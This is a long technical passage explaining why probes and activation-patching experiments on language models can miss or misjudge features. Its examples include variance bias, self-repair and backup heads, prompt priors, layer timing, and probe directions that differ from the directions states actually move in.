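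Researchers use these terms differently. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) uses "encoding" for any positive mutual information and "decodability" for recovery by a stated family of readouts to within a stated error. Under its definition, the readout must take only the state as input, because an outside observation could supply information that the state lacks. The learned prompt in *Future Lens* does not meet this requirement, because the run that receives the state also contains the true token "New".

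We can still measure what a state adds to such extra input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses a conditional version for a known variable $W$. It is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when the readers in $\mathcal V$ are given only $W$, minus the uncertainty that remains when they are also given $h$. In *Future Lens*, $Y$ is "York" and $W$ is "New". The learned prompt's score gives evidence about the uncertainty with both $W$ and $h$, and retraining on shuffled states would estimate the uncertainty with $W$ alone.

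### What makes a signal prominent

A property can be encoded, in that a trained probe can recover it, and still have no effect on the layers above, because those layers were not trained for the experiment. A feature's prominence is how strongly and accessibly a state carries it, and so how readily layers without that training respond to it. Prominence has no single scale. At least four factors contribute to it, and they can vary separately.

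The easiest aspect of prominence to measure is a feature's share of variance, the fraction of the variation among hidden states that is associated with the feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 binary inputs. The network had to report two independent features, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). It reported both perfectly on a held-out test set.

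Lampinen and colleagues then examined the layer just before the output. For each feature $f$ they fitted a linear regression that predicts the state $\phi(x)$ from the feature's value, and computed, in essence,

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert \phi(x) - \hat\phi_f(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat\phi_f(x)$ is the prediction and the average state has been subtracted from $\phi(x)$. The two features have the same role at this point, because the network reads each off the layer with a linear classification. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report.

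A researcher who simplified these states could easily lose the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, because networks usually learn simple features first and features learned early account for more of the variance in the hidden states. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the simple and hard features but didn't close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many non-equivalent ways, which spreads the feature's variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and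 also counted the variance from all patterns of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

Researchers found similar biases towards features that are common in the training data and, in transformers, towards features that appear earlier in the model's output. The biases do not always run in the same direction. In some ResNet image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

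Whether a reader can recover a feature depends on the signal-to-noise ratio as well as variance. This ratio compares the size of the feature's effect with that of everything else that moves the state in the same direction. A small signal can be easier to read than a large one if its direction has less noise.

How simply the information is encoded also matters, as the example of the matching signs showed. Lampinen and colleagues discuss the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A network built this way could use a quantity at every step while a reader without the key would see only what looked like noise.

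Finally, the signal has to lie where the later layers read. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, demonstrate this at the last step of the model, where it turns the final state into logits. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Its preference depends on

$$s_{\text{are}} - s_{\text{is}} = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}),$$

where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the rows for the two words in the readout, the matrix that produces the logits. A signal about the number of keys has no effect on this choice unless it has a component along the difference between those rows.

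He and colleagues tracked the open model Pythia-6.9B through its training. By step 512, a linear probe could read the subject's number from the final state almost perfectly, while the model still chose between the verb forms at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the result did not come from surface features of the text. The state therefore encoded the subject's number before the model's readout was aligned with that information.

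In one case, replacing a smaller Pythia model's own readout at step 1,000 with its readout from the end of training raised accuracy on the same hidden states from 80.0% to 92.5%. That gain is fragile, because accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible. The model's own answers also lagged behind the probe mostly in early training, and on several tasks they later caught up.

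### A toy example

Suppose a hidden state has just two coordinates. Feature A sets the first to $+5$ or $-5$, and feature B sets the second to $+0.2$ or $-0.2$. The two features are independent, each takes either value half the time, and both coordinates carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total variance is the sum of what A, B and the noise contribute:

$$25 + 0.04 + 2 \times 0.01 = 25.06.$$

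B accounts for $0.04/25.06$, or 0.16%, of the variance, and A for nearly all the rest. B would be invisible in a plot of these states. But a reader that checks whether the second coordinate is above or below zero is right 97.7% of the time, because it makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction. For linear readers, B has about 0.91 bits of usable information and A has 1 bit, although A has 625 times the variance.

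Now suppose the next layer contains a unit that fires only if the second coordinate is above 1. When B is positive, the noise would have to add another 0.8, or eight standard deviations, to make the unit fire, which happens less than once in a quadrillion cases. A researcher could replace a state where B is negative with one where B is positive and see no change in this unit.

Two changes to the example show how the components of prominence come apart.

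| Version | B's share of variance | Accuracy of a threshold at zero | Unit fires when B is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16% | 97.7% | practically never |
| Noise four times as large | 0.16% | 69.1% | 2.3% |
| Second coordinate, noise included, multiplied by 10 | 13.3% | 97.7% | 84.1% |

More noise makes B much harder to read but barely changes its share of the variance. Multiplying the coordinate by 10 adds no information, since dividing by 10 reverses it, but it brings the signal within the unit's range. The later layer could do the same with a larger weight on that coordinate. That may be how Lampinen and colleagues' network classifies its low-variance feature perfectly.

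Information that accounts for a small share of the variance is also easier to misread when the reader's direction is slightly off. With an error of only 2.3 degrees, the reader picks up 0.2 from A, as much as it gets from B. The two contributions cancel when A and B have opposite effects, which happens in half of all cases. The reader performs at chance in those cases, so its overall accuracy drops to about 75%. Training can correct such an error in a probe, but patching doesn't change the later layers, so any such error in them remains.

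### Encoded, prominent and used

A model uses a feature if its behaviour causally depends on it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* expresses this with an intervention. Let $\mathrm{do}(M=m)$ mean that someone sets the feature $M$ to the value $m$ and leaves everything else to follow. The model does not use $M$ if

$$P(\text{output} \mid \mathrm{do}(M=m_1)) = P(\text{output} \mid \mathrm{do}(M=m_2))$$

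for all values $m_1$ and $m_2$. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* proves that a readout may recover a feature perfectly even though this equation holds. The proof needs only a classifier whose prediction depends on some other variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same separation a principle of method. Its practical advice is to change or remove the information selectively and check whether later computation changes as expected.

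Some researchers measure use without intervening. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) compares the information in the final state with the information in the model's answer. With $V$ for the correct value, $H_k$ for the state and $Y_k$ for the answer, it defines

$$\eta_k = \frac{I(V;Y_k)}{I(V;H_k)},$$

which the data-processing inequality keeps between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that the state holds the right value while the answer ignores it.

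The injectivity theorem implies that if the prompt determines $V$, the denominator of this ratio always equals the full entropy of $V$, so the ratio depends only on the model's answers, not on the state. In practice, the paper replaces the denominator with a probe's performance, which makes the ratio informative but dependent on the choice of probe. A separate weakness of the numerator is that an answer may be correlated with $V$ because the model relies on something else that tends to accompany $V$.

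A model's answer can leave out information that its scores contain. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which a label $Z$ is 0 or 1 and the model's scores for the two options are 0 and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses the first option. But the second score is $-2$ when $Z$ is 0 and $-1$ when $Z$ is 1, so the label can be determined exactly from it. The label affects the scores but never the choice, so whether the model "uses" it depends on which output one measures.

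A feature's prominence doesn't closely match how much the network uses it, either. To test whether their network used the two features, Lampinen and colleagues added and subtracted the difference between the hidden states with and without each feature. They could reverse the network's output for either feature on every test item without changing its output for the other. The hard feature needed much smaller edits than the easy one, so the network used the hard feature fully even though it had about a tenth of the variance.

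*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. A patch replaces everything a token carries, so those tokens may have carried an intermediate result that later layers use to compute the count.

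If the middle-layer tokens did carry the count itself, they carried it in a form those probes could not decode. The model's later layers also decode hidden states, and if a feature changes the output through a hidden state, those layers can by definition recover it. Such a feature can therefore be absent from the state only relative to a set of decoders that excludes the later layers.

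## How the receiving prompt, the layer and backup components hide a signal

Patching a hidden state into another run may leave the output unchanged even if the state encodes a feature that the model's later layers can decode. The output also depends on the wording of the receiving prompt, how many layers remain after the edit, what information the edit overwrites, and whether other components perform the same function.

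### Expectations in the receiving prompt

The layers after a graft can add knowledge of their own, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned, and that knowledge can also hide a signal. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's usual associations, such as broccoli with green, can override a hidden state from a text about purple broccoli.

In one experiment, researchers ran a model on prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli" and copied the hidden state at "broccoli" over the one at the placeholder "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?". The model answered with the colour from the source prompt less often for nouns with a strong usual colour than for other nouns. The drop averaged 18.84% and ranged from 11.84% to 28.47%.

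Uneven training text contributes to this. Gong and colleagues used an open reproduction of Llama's training data to count how often each noun occurs with its two most common colours. In Llama-3.2-1B, each one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two counts multiplied the odds of a bias by about 9. But the gap predicts little about a single noun. A biased noun had a larger gap than an unbiased one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

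Their remedy, BALOR, compares the grafted run with a run in which the word "broccoli" itself stands in place of the placeholder. That second run shows what the model would answer from its general knowledge. If $d_{\text{graft}}$ and $d_{\text{plain}}$ are the logit differences between "purple" and "green" in the two runs, BALOR answers according to

$$d = d_{\text{graft}} + \alpha\,(d_{\text{graft}} - d_{\text{plain}}),$$

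where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is −4 in the plain run and −1 in the grafted run. The graft has multiplied the odds of "purple" by about 20, but the model still answers "green". With $\alpha = 1$ the corrected difference is $-1 + 3 = 2$, and the answer becomes "purple".

The table shows how often each model gave the source prompt's colour for nouns with a strong usual colour. In the open question, the receiving prompt contained a few examples and the model had to name a colour without being offered two options.

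| Model | Choice of two, plain graft | Choice of two, BALOR | Open question, plain graft | Open question, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

Asking Llama-2-7B only the open question would have revealed the colour in about one state in twenty. Its 49.4% on the two-option question is no evidence that the model recovered the colour, because Gong and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, and a model that always picks the first option would score exactly 50%.

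BALOR could also produce false positives. The source colour was always the noun's second most common colour. If a graft only blurs the noun's identity, "green" loses some of its lead over "purple", and the correction amplifies that loss as if it were evidence for "purple". A graft from "Here is a broccoli", which names no colour, would measure how much of the gain arises this way. To find out only whether a signal is there, one can compare the graft with a plain run, and the shift from −4 to −1 is informative without the correction.

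### Too few layers left, or too late

Gong and colleagues also had to choose the layer at which to copy the state. They scored each layer on how clearly its state favoured the source colour and on how much the final answer still responded to changes along the colour's direction. In Llama-3.2-1B the two scores were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.15), so a graft may have no effect at a layer where the information is easy to find.

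A two-step question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires a model to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced both steps in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models by inserting their hidden states into a prompt that asks for a description. States from the first entity's token (here "Imagine") revealed the intermediate answer (here Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. In the middle layers, information moved to the last token, where the final answer appeared in later layers.

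This sequence limits the layers at which a patch can work. Once the necessary information has moved from "Imagine" to the last token, changing the state at "Imagine" does little, even if that state still encodes Lennon. The timing can also go wrong without any intervention. When Llama-3-8B failed, Lennon (or the equivalent) first became readable at layer 11.9 on average, after information had started to move to the last token at layer 7.5. When it succeeded, the stages came in the expected order, at layers 8.9 and 10.2 on average. These averages cover only cases in which Biran and colleagues detected each stage, so they are suggestive rather than exact.

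To test whether failures came from running out of layers, they took questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each step separately. They saved a state from a later layer and wrote it back at the same token in an earlier layer:

$$h_{\ell_t}(t) \leftarrow h_{\ell_s}(t), \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s.$$

The model could then process the state again with layers it had already used. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token, writing the state back produced the right answer for at least one pair of layers. Writing the state at "Imagine" back into a high layer never worked in Llama-2-13B, the model whose successes the paper maps in detail.

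The 32% to 66% figure comes from an exhaustive search. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and a question counted as solved if any pair worked. That criterion suits a claim that the information was usable somewhere, but a researcher who tried only one pair would usually have got a null result on the same questions.

### Patching states from written reasoning

Two studies from 2026 search across tokens as well as layers. Both use chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 1,319 school-level word problems. The models solved 84.6% and 89.2% of the problems with written steps, but 8.7% and 19.8% when told to give only the answer. The researchers then copied the state at each token of the written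 steps, at about half of the layers, into the last token of the answer-only prompt for the same problem.

At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. Llama's written steps had ended in a wrong answer for 211 problems, and at least one patch succeeded for all but six of these. Because each problem had well over 2,000 patch attempts, the success rate of individual patches is more informative. It averaged about 31% in Llama's middle layers and 20% in its early ones.

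Success depended on how long the model could write after the patch. When it could write a full solution, patching the best single location in the first quarter of the written steps solved 80% of problems, compared with at most 24% for the best location in any other quarter. When it could write fewer than 25 tokens, patching the last quarter worked best. An experimenter who looked only at the first few tokens of output would have dismissed the most effective patches as null results.

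In the experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues, the receiving prompt still contains the whole problem, so a patch may simply cause the model to write out its reasoning and solve the problem in the ordinary way. The results can therefore be explained without their conclusion that single states can encode enough information to solve the task. In Llama, patches that led to a full written solution were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those followed by a bare answer. Patching states at verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for states at the numbers going into a calculation.

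Qwen's results at its final layer support the same conclusion. A patch there can directly change only the first generated token, because no layers remain above it and later tokens never attend to that layer's output. Yet patching this layer gave Qwen its highest success rate, 35.3%. Some of those successes were problems that Qwen also solved without a patch, but the rest needed only a different first token. Forcing the same first token without a patch would provide a baseline, as shuffled states would for Future Lens.

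To test whether disturbing the hidden state was enough to produce the right answer, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced about 65,000 successful patches with random vectors of the same length. The right answer still appeared in 20.7% of cases, so disturbance accounts for roughly a fifth of the successes and the rest depend on what the state contains. That content could still be little more than a cue to start explaining.

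In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the experiment to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, date arithmetic and film recommendations. On average, 17% of the states in Llama and 28% in Qwen led to the right answer when copied at the late layer they analysed. So a researcher who patched one randomly chosen state in Llama would see a wrong answer about five times in six, although 96% of questions had at least one state that worked. By the injectivity theorem, each of these states determines the entire question, so missing information about the question can't explain the failures.

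The states that work differ systematically from those that fail. A linear probe given one of each ranked the successful state higher 84% of the time in Llama and 80% in Qwen. Early states succeed more often, so the probe might only be detecting position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes after shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The controls were right only 55% and 53% of the time, so position leaves most of the difference unexplained.

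They then averaged the successful and the failed states of each question separately. The two averages were only about 27 degrees apart in Llama and 21 in Qwen. In Llama, rotating the last state of the answer-only prompt towards the successful average raised accuracy from 46% to 80%, and rotating it towards the failed average lowered accuracy to 9%. Rotating it towards the successful average and away from the failed one at the same time raised accuracy to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. In Qwen, this combined rotation raised accuracy from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% for written reasoning.

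These gains are less impressive than they look, because the labels depend on the correct answers. If the right answer to a question is "yes", its successful states are by definition those that make the model answer "yes". Their average may just be a direction for "yes", which would raise accuracy even if no state held a solution. On Causal Judgement, a yes-or-no task, the probe for Qwen barely distinguished successful states from failed ones (52%), yet the directions brought accuracy to 86%.

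When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, the gain vanished. They infer that each question has its own direction, but directions that just encoded "yes" or "no" would also cancel when averaged. That explanation is less plausible for word problems, which have many possible answers, but there the directions only matched written reasoning in Llama and fell short of it in Qwen. They also trained a model to predict the directions from the answer-only prompt, without access to the answers, and this brought no improvement.

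### What a replacement erases

A patch that replaces a whole state removes whatever the receiving run had computed at that point. Suppose a prompt asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and a researcher replaces the state at its last token with one from "The performer of Imagine is". The new state may encode John Lennon, but the old state also encoded that the question asks for a spouse, and the patch removes that. The model might then answer "John Lennon". If the researcher measures success by the score of "Yoko Ono", the patch will seem to have failed, even though it supplied the performer's identity, which the model needed.

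*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for experiments that try to locate newly learned facts. A patch at an early layer may overwrite information that the last token needs to select what to fetch from other tokens, and a patch at a late layer may remove what attention has already fetched. Either way, researchers can't tell whether a component extracts a fact or only passes it on.

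Their alternative leaves the hidden states in place and changes the weights that process them. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with copying a state into an unrelated prompt.) They start with a pretrained model and a copy fine-tuned on new facts, such as which actors appear together in an invented film. For each component $c$ at each token $t$, the combined model uses

$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0,\\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1,\end{cases}$$

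where the researcher chooses the switches $\gamma_c(t)$. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places gave accuracy close to zero.

This method avoids the overwriting problem, but it locates only what fine-tuning changed between two versions of a model. So it can't show whether a particular hidden state in an ordinary model encodes a particular feature.

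### States from another model

The layers above a graft may also be unable to use a state because it comes from elsewhere, such as another model. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass information from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M by training a linear map to translate the small model's states into those of the large one. The translated states appeared to match closely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction).

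They then had the large model answer 396 multi-step reasoning questions and inserted the translated states about two thirds of the way through its layers.

| States in the large model | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Its own, no edit | 8.8% |
| Its own, reinserted by the same code | 8.8% |
| Translated states added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Translated states as replacements | 0.25% |
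| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.76% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0% |

Reinserting the model's own states did no harm, so the code worked. The translated states were far too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the model's own states, but correcting this barely helped. The remaining error was in their direction. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves a perpendicular component of about 24% of the state's length. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, even the average successful states of two different questions from the same task had a cosine of 0.83 in Llama and 0.90 in Qwen. Much of a high similarity may therefore reflect what all states have in common, while the part specific to a question is wrong.

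The low-strength addition gave a null result of another kind, since the 95% interval for its gain over no edit included zero. This is weak evidence about whether the small model's states held useful information. When Zhang and Xin let the small model pass on information as ordinary text, the large model scored 8.3%, no better than without help. The experiment therefore had no positive control, meaning a case in which useful information from the small model demonstrably improved the answers.

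Transfer between models can work in other settings. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that inserting hidden states from Vicuna-7B into the larger Vicuna-13B improved descriptions of entities. Zhang and Xin therefore limit their conclusion to one pair of models, one layer and one type of map.

### Two components with the same signal

A patch may also change nothing because the model has a second source for the same information. Suppose components A and B each carry a signal for "Paris", and the model answers "Paris" if either is active. Both are active in the source run and neither in the receiving run.

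| Experiment | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source run, unaltered | on | on | Paris |
| Remove A from the source run | off | on | Paris |
| Remove B from the source run | on | off | Paris |
| Remove both | off | off | Rome |
| Copy A into the receiving run | on | off | Paris |
| Copy B into the receiving run | off | on | Paris |

When the model needs the signal from only one of two components, removing either one has no effect, and someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that neither matters. Yet copying either one in changes the answer. If the model needed both signals, removing either component would change the answer, but copying in only one would not.

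The removal tests fail here because either signal alone is enough. If the two contributions added up, removing A would halve the total, and the logit difference would show the drop. Testing components jointly would expose the redundancy, but a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs to test, and a signal might have three or more sources.

In the example, B is active all along. Real models also contain components that change their behaviour after an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this with a small equation. Let $u$ be the input, $x=u$ the component under study, $f$ a later component, and $y = x + f(x,u)$ the output. Suppose $f$ outputs zero when $x$ has its normal value, and $u$ when $x$ has any other value.

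In the intact model, $x$ supplies the whole output and $f$ contributes nothing. If a researcher sets $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies $u$ instead, so the output stays the same. An output can also stay fixed through erasure, where $f = -x$. The later component then cancels the earlier one, so the output is zero whatever the value of $x$.

McGrath and colleagues looked for such behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each attention layer's importance by its direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers,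 the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also damage later layers.

Two responses accounted for the difference. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

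Researchers had suspected that models learn this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model learned it without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the analysis with single attention heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They define

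$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The ablation then reveals two fifths of what the head contributed.

They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. A small average effect may therefore hide large drops on some tokens and gains on others.

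Part of the repair involves no backup component. Before computing logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. With $S$ and $S'$ for the factor before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

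Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it lowers the factor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in scale hides almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they caution that this figure is rough. They suggest holding the factor fixed during an ablation, or at least not replacing the head's output with zeros, because that changes the state's length the most.

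In a second mechanism, removing a head weakens the erasure of its output by later neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The same neuron should dampen a signal that a patch adds, since it responds to the signal whatever its source. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The repairing neurons varied between prompts, so a researcher can't simply switch off a fixed set.

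Rushing and Nanda also discuss one hypothesis for why backup heads exist, in which each layer improves on a running guess and several heads can perform the same task. Under this hypothesis, the first head to detect that the task is needed performs it and signals that it is done. If a researcher removes that head, the task is still undone, so a later head performs it. As supporting evidence, they gave backup heads the hidden state that the usual heads read, and the backups began to do the same job. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

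Repair is usually partial, so it is more likely to shrink an effect than to eliminate it. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda therefore both expect ablations to retain some signal, although the measured effect of a moderately important component could fall below a researcher's threshold. Comparing a component's direct and total effects helps identify these cases. A head with a large direct effect but almost no total effect probably either has a backup or was being cancelled by a later component.

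Later experiments by Nief and colleagues give more evidence of redundancy. A fine-tuned model can attach a new fact to the actor's name while processing it, or retrieve the fact at the last token. For some models and sentence forms, using the fine-tuned weights at just one of these places was enough for good accuracy. When Nief and colleagues used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token, three of their four models almost never recovered the fact, while GPT-2 XL did much better. The same removal test can thus make the last token look essential in one model and much less important in another.

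## How the direction, size and form of an edit hide a feature

Copying a whole hidden state carries over everything the state encodes. To test a single feature, researchers usually change the state along one direction and leave the rest alone. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch is

$$h \leftarrow h + \big(h^{\text{source}}\cdot v - h\cdot v\big)\,v,$$

so the receiving state takes on the source state's value along $v$ and keeps its own values in every perpendicular direction. This avoids overwriting the rest of the state, but it adds new ways to get a null result. The researcher has to choose the direction, how far to move along it, and how to write the change into the state.

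### Reading a feature and moving it

The weights that best read a feature from a hidden state need not point in the direction the state moves when the feature changes. This is a problem for edits along the weight vector of a trained linear probe, which is an obvious choice of direction. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best decoder has weights $(1,-1)$. But when the brain signal changes, the recording moves along $(1,0)$, because the second channel contains none of that signal.

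In their next example, the average recording is $(1.5, 0)$ in one condition and $(-1.5, 0)$ in the other. Only the first channel's average differs, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the optimal classifier uses the second channel to cancel some of the noise in the first. Its weights are proportional to $(1,2)$, which gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

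Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state behaved like these channels, and a researcher patched along the classifier's direction from one condition to the other. The natural difference is 3 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, but the patch moves the state by $(0.6, 1.2)$ on average. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate receives a fifth of the natural change, while one that reads with weights $(1,2)$ receives all of it, since $0.6 + 2\times 1.2 = 3$. The size of the effect therefore depends on the weights of the later layers, which were not used to train the classifier. The patch also shifts the second coordinate by about three of its standard deviations, to values the model would rarely encounter.

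Haufe and colleagues give a formula for converting a decoder's weights $w$ into the direction in which the signal appears, which they call an activation pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot h)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the second example this turns $(1,2)$ into a multiple of $(1,0)$. Subtracting the average state in one condition from the average in the other gives the same direction without a decoder. Jalal-Kamali's clarification direction, for instance, was a difference of averages, so it was a pattern in this sense.

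### Why unregularised probes point in quiet directions

The mismatch can be extreme in a language model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study probes that predict a number $f_j$ from a hidden state $h_j$. With averages subtracted from both, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_j (w\cdot h_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares, or OLS. The weight on each direction follows in three steps.

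1. Describe the states by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of state $j$ along one of them, and $w$ now the probe's weight on it.
2. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms cancel, and each weight minimises its own sum, $\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\big(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\big) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing by the number of samples $n$ gives

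$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\sigma_z^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target will typically have a covariance with it of about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$. Without a penalty, the weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as the variance along the direction shrinks. With a penalty, the weight's denominator can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight goes to zero instead.

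Suppose we have 10,000 samples and a target with standard deviation 1. The model uses direction A, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, but not direction B, which has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a chance covariance of 0.0001 with the target.

| Penalty | Weight on A | Weight on B | Share of the natural change in A that a patch along the probe produces |
|---|---|---|---|
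| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.25 | 1 | 6% |
| $\lambda = 1000$ | 0.244 | 0.001 | nearly 100% |

B varies so little that it barely affects the first probe's predictions. The probe therefore predicts the feature well even though it points almost entirely along B. A real hidden state can have thousands of directions like B.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts that gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19". The next token is the decade digit, so averaging the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected decade. They trained probes to predict the birth year from the layer 8 state at the last token of the name. They then patched along each probe's direction from one person to another and measured the squared error between the expected decade and the source person's true decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search to train a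 direction that directly minimises this error.

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Intervention-trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The loss without any intervention is also 13.7, so the probe that read the birth year best had no effect as an edit. Someone who tried only that probe might have concluded that the model doesn't use the birth year at this site, but two other directions in the same states roughly halved the loss. The researchers also searched for other ways to combine the 100 components with the largest weights in the OLS probe, but found no effective direction.

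The probe losses in the table come from the training data, and a check on held-out data would have shown that the OLS probe was overfit. In a separate 80/20 split, its loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. This check does not always catch a probe that fails at steering. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, the OLS probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet steering with it still had no effect.

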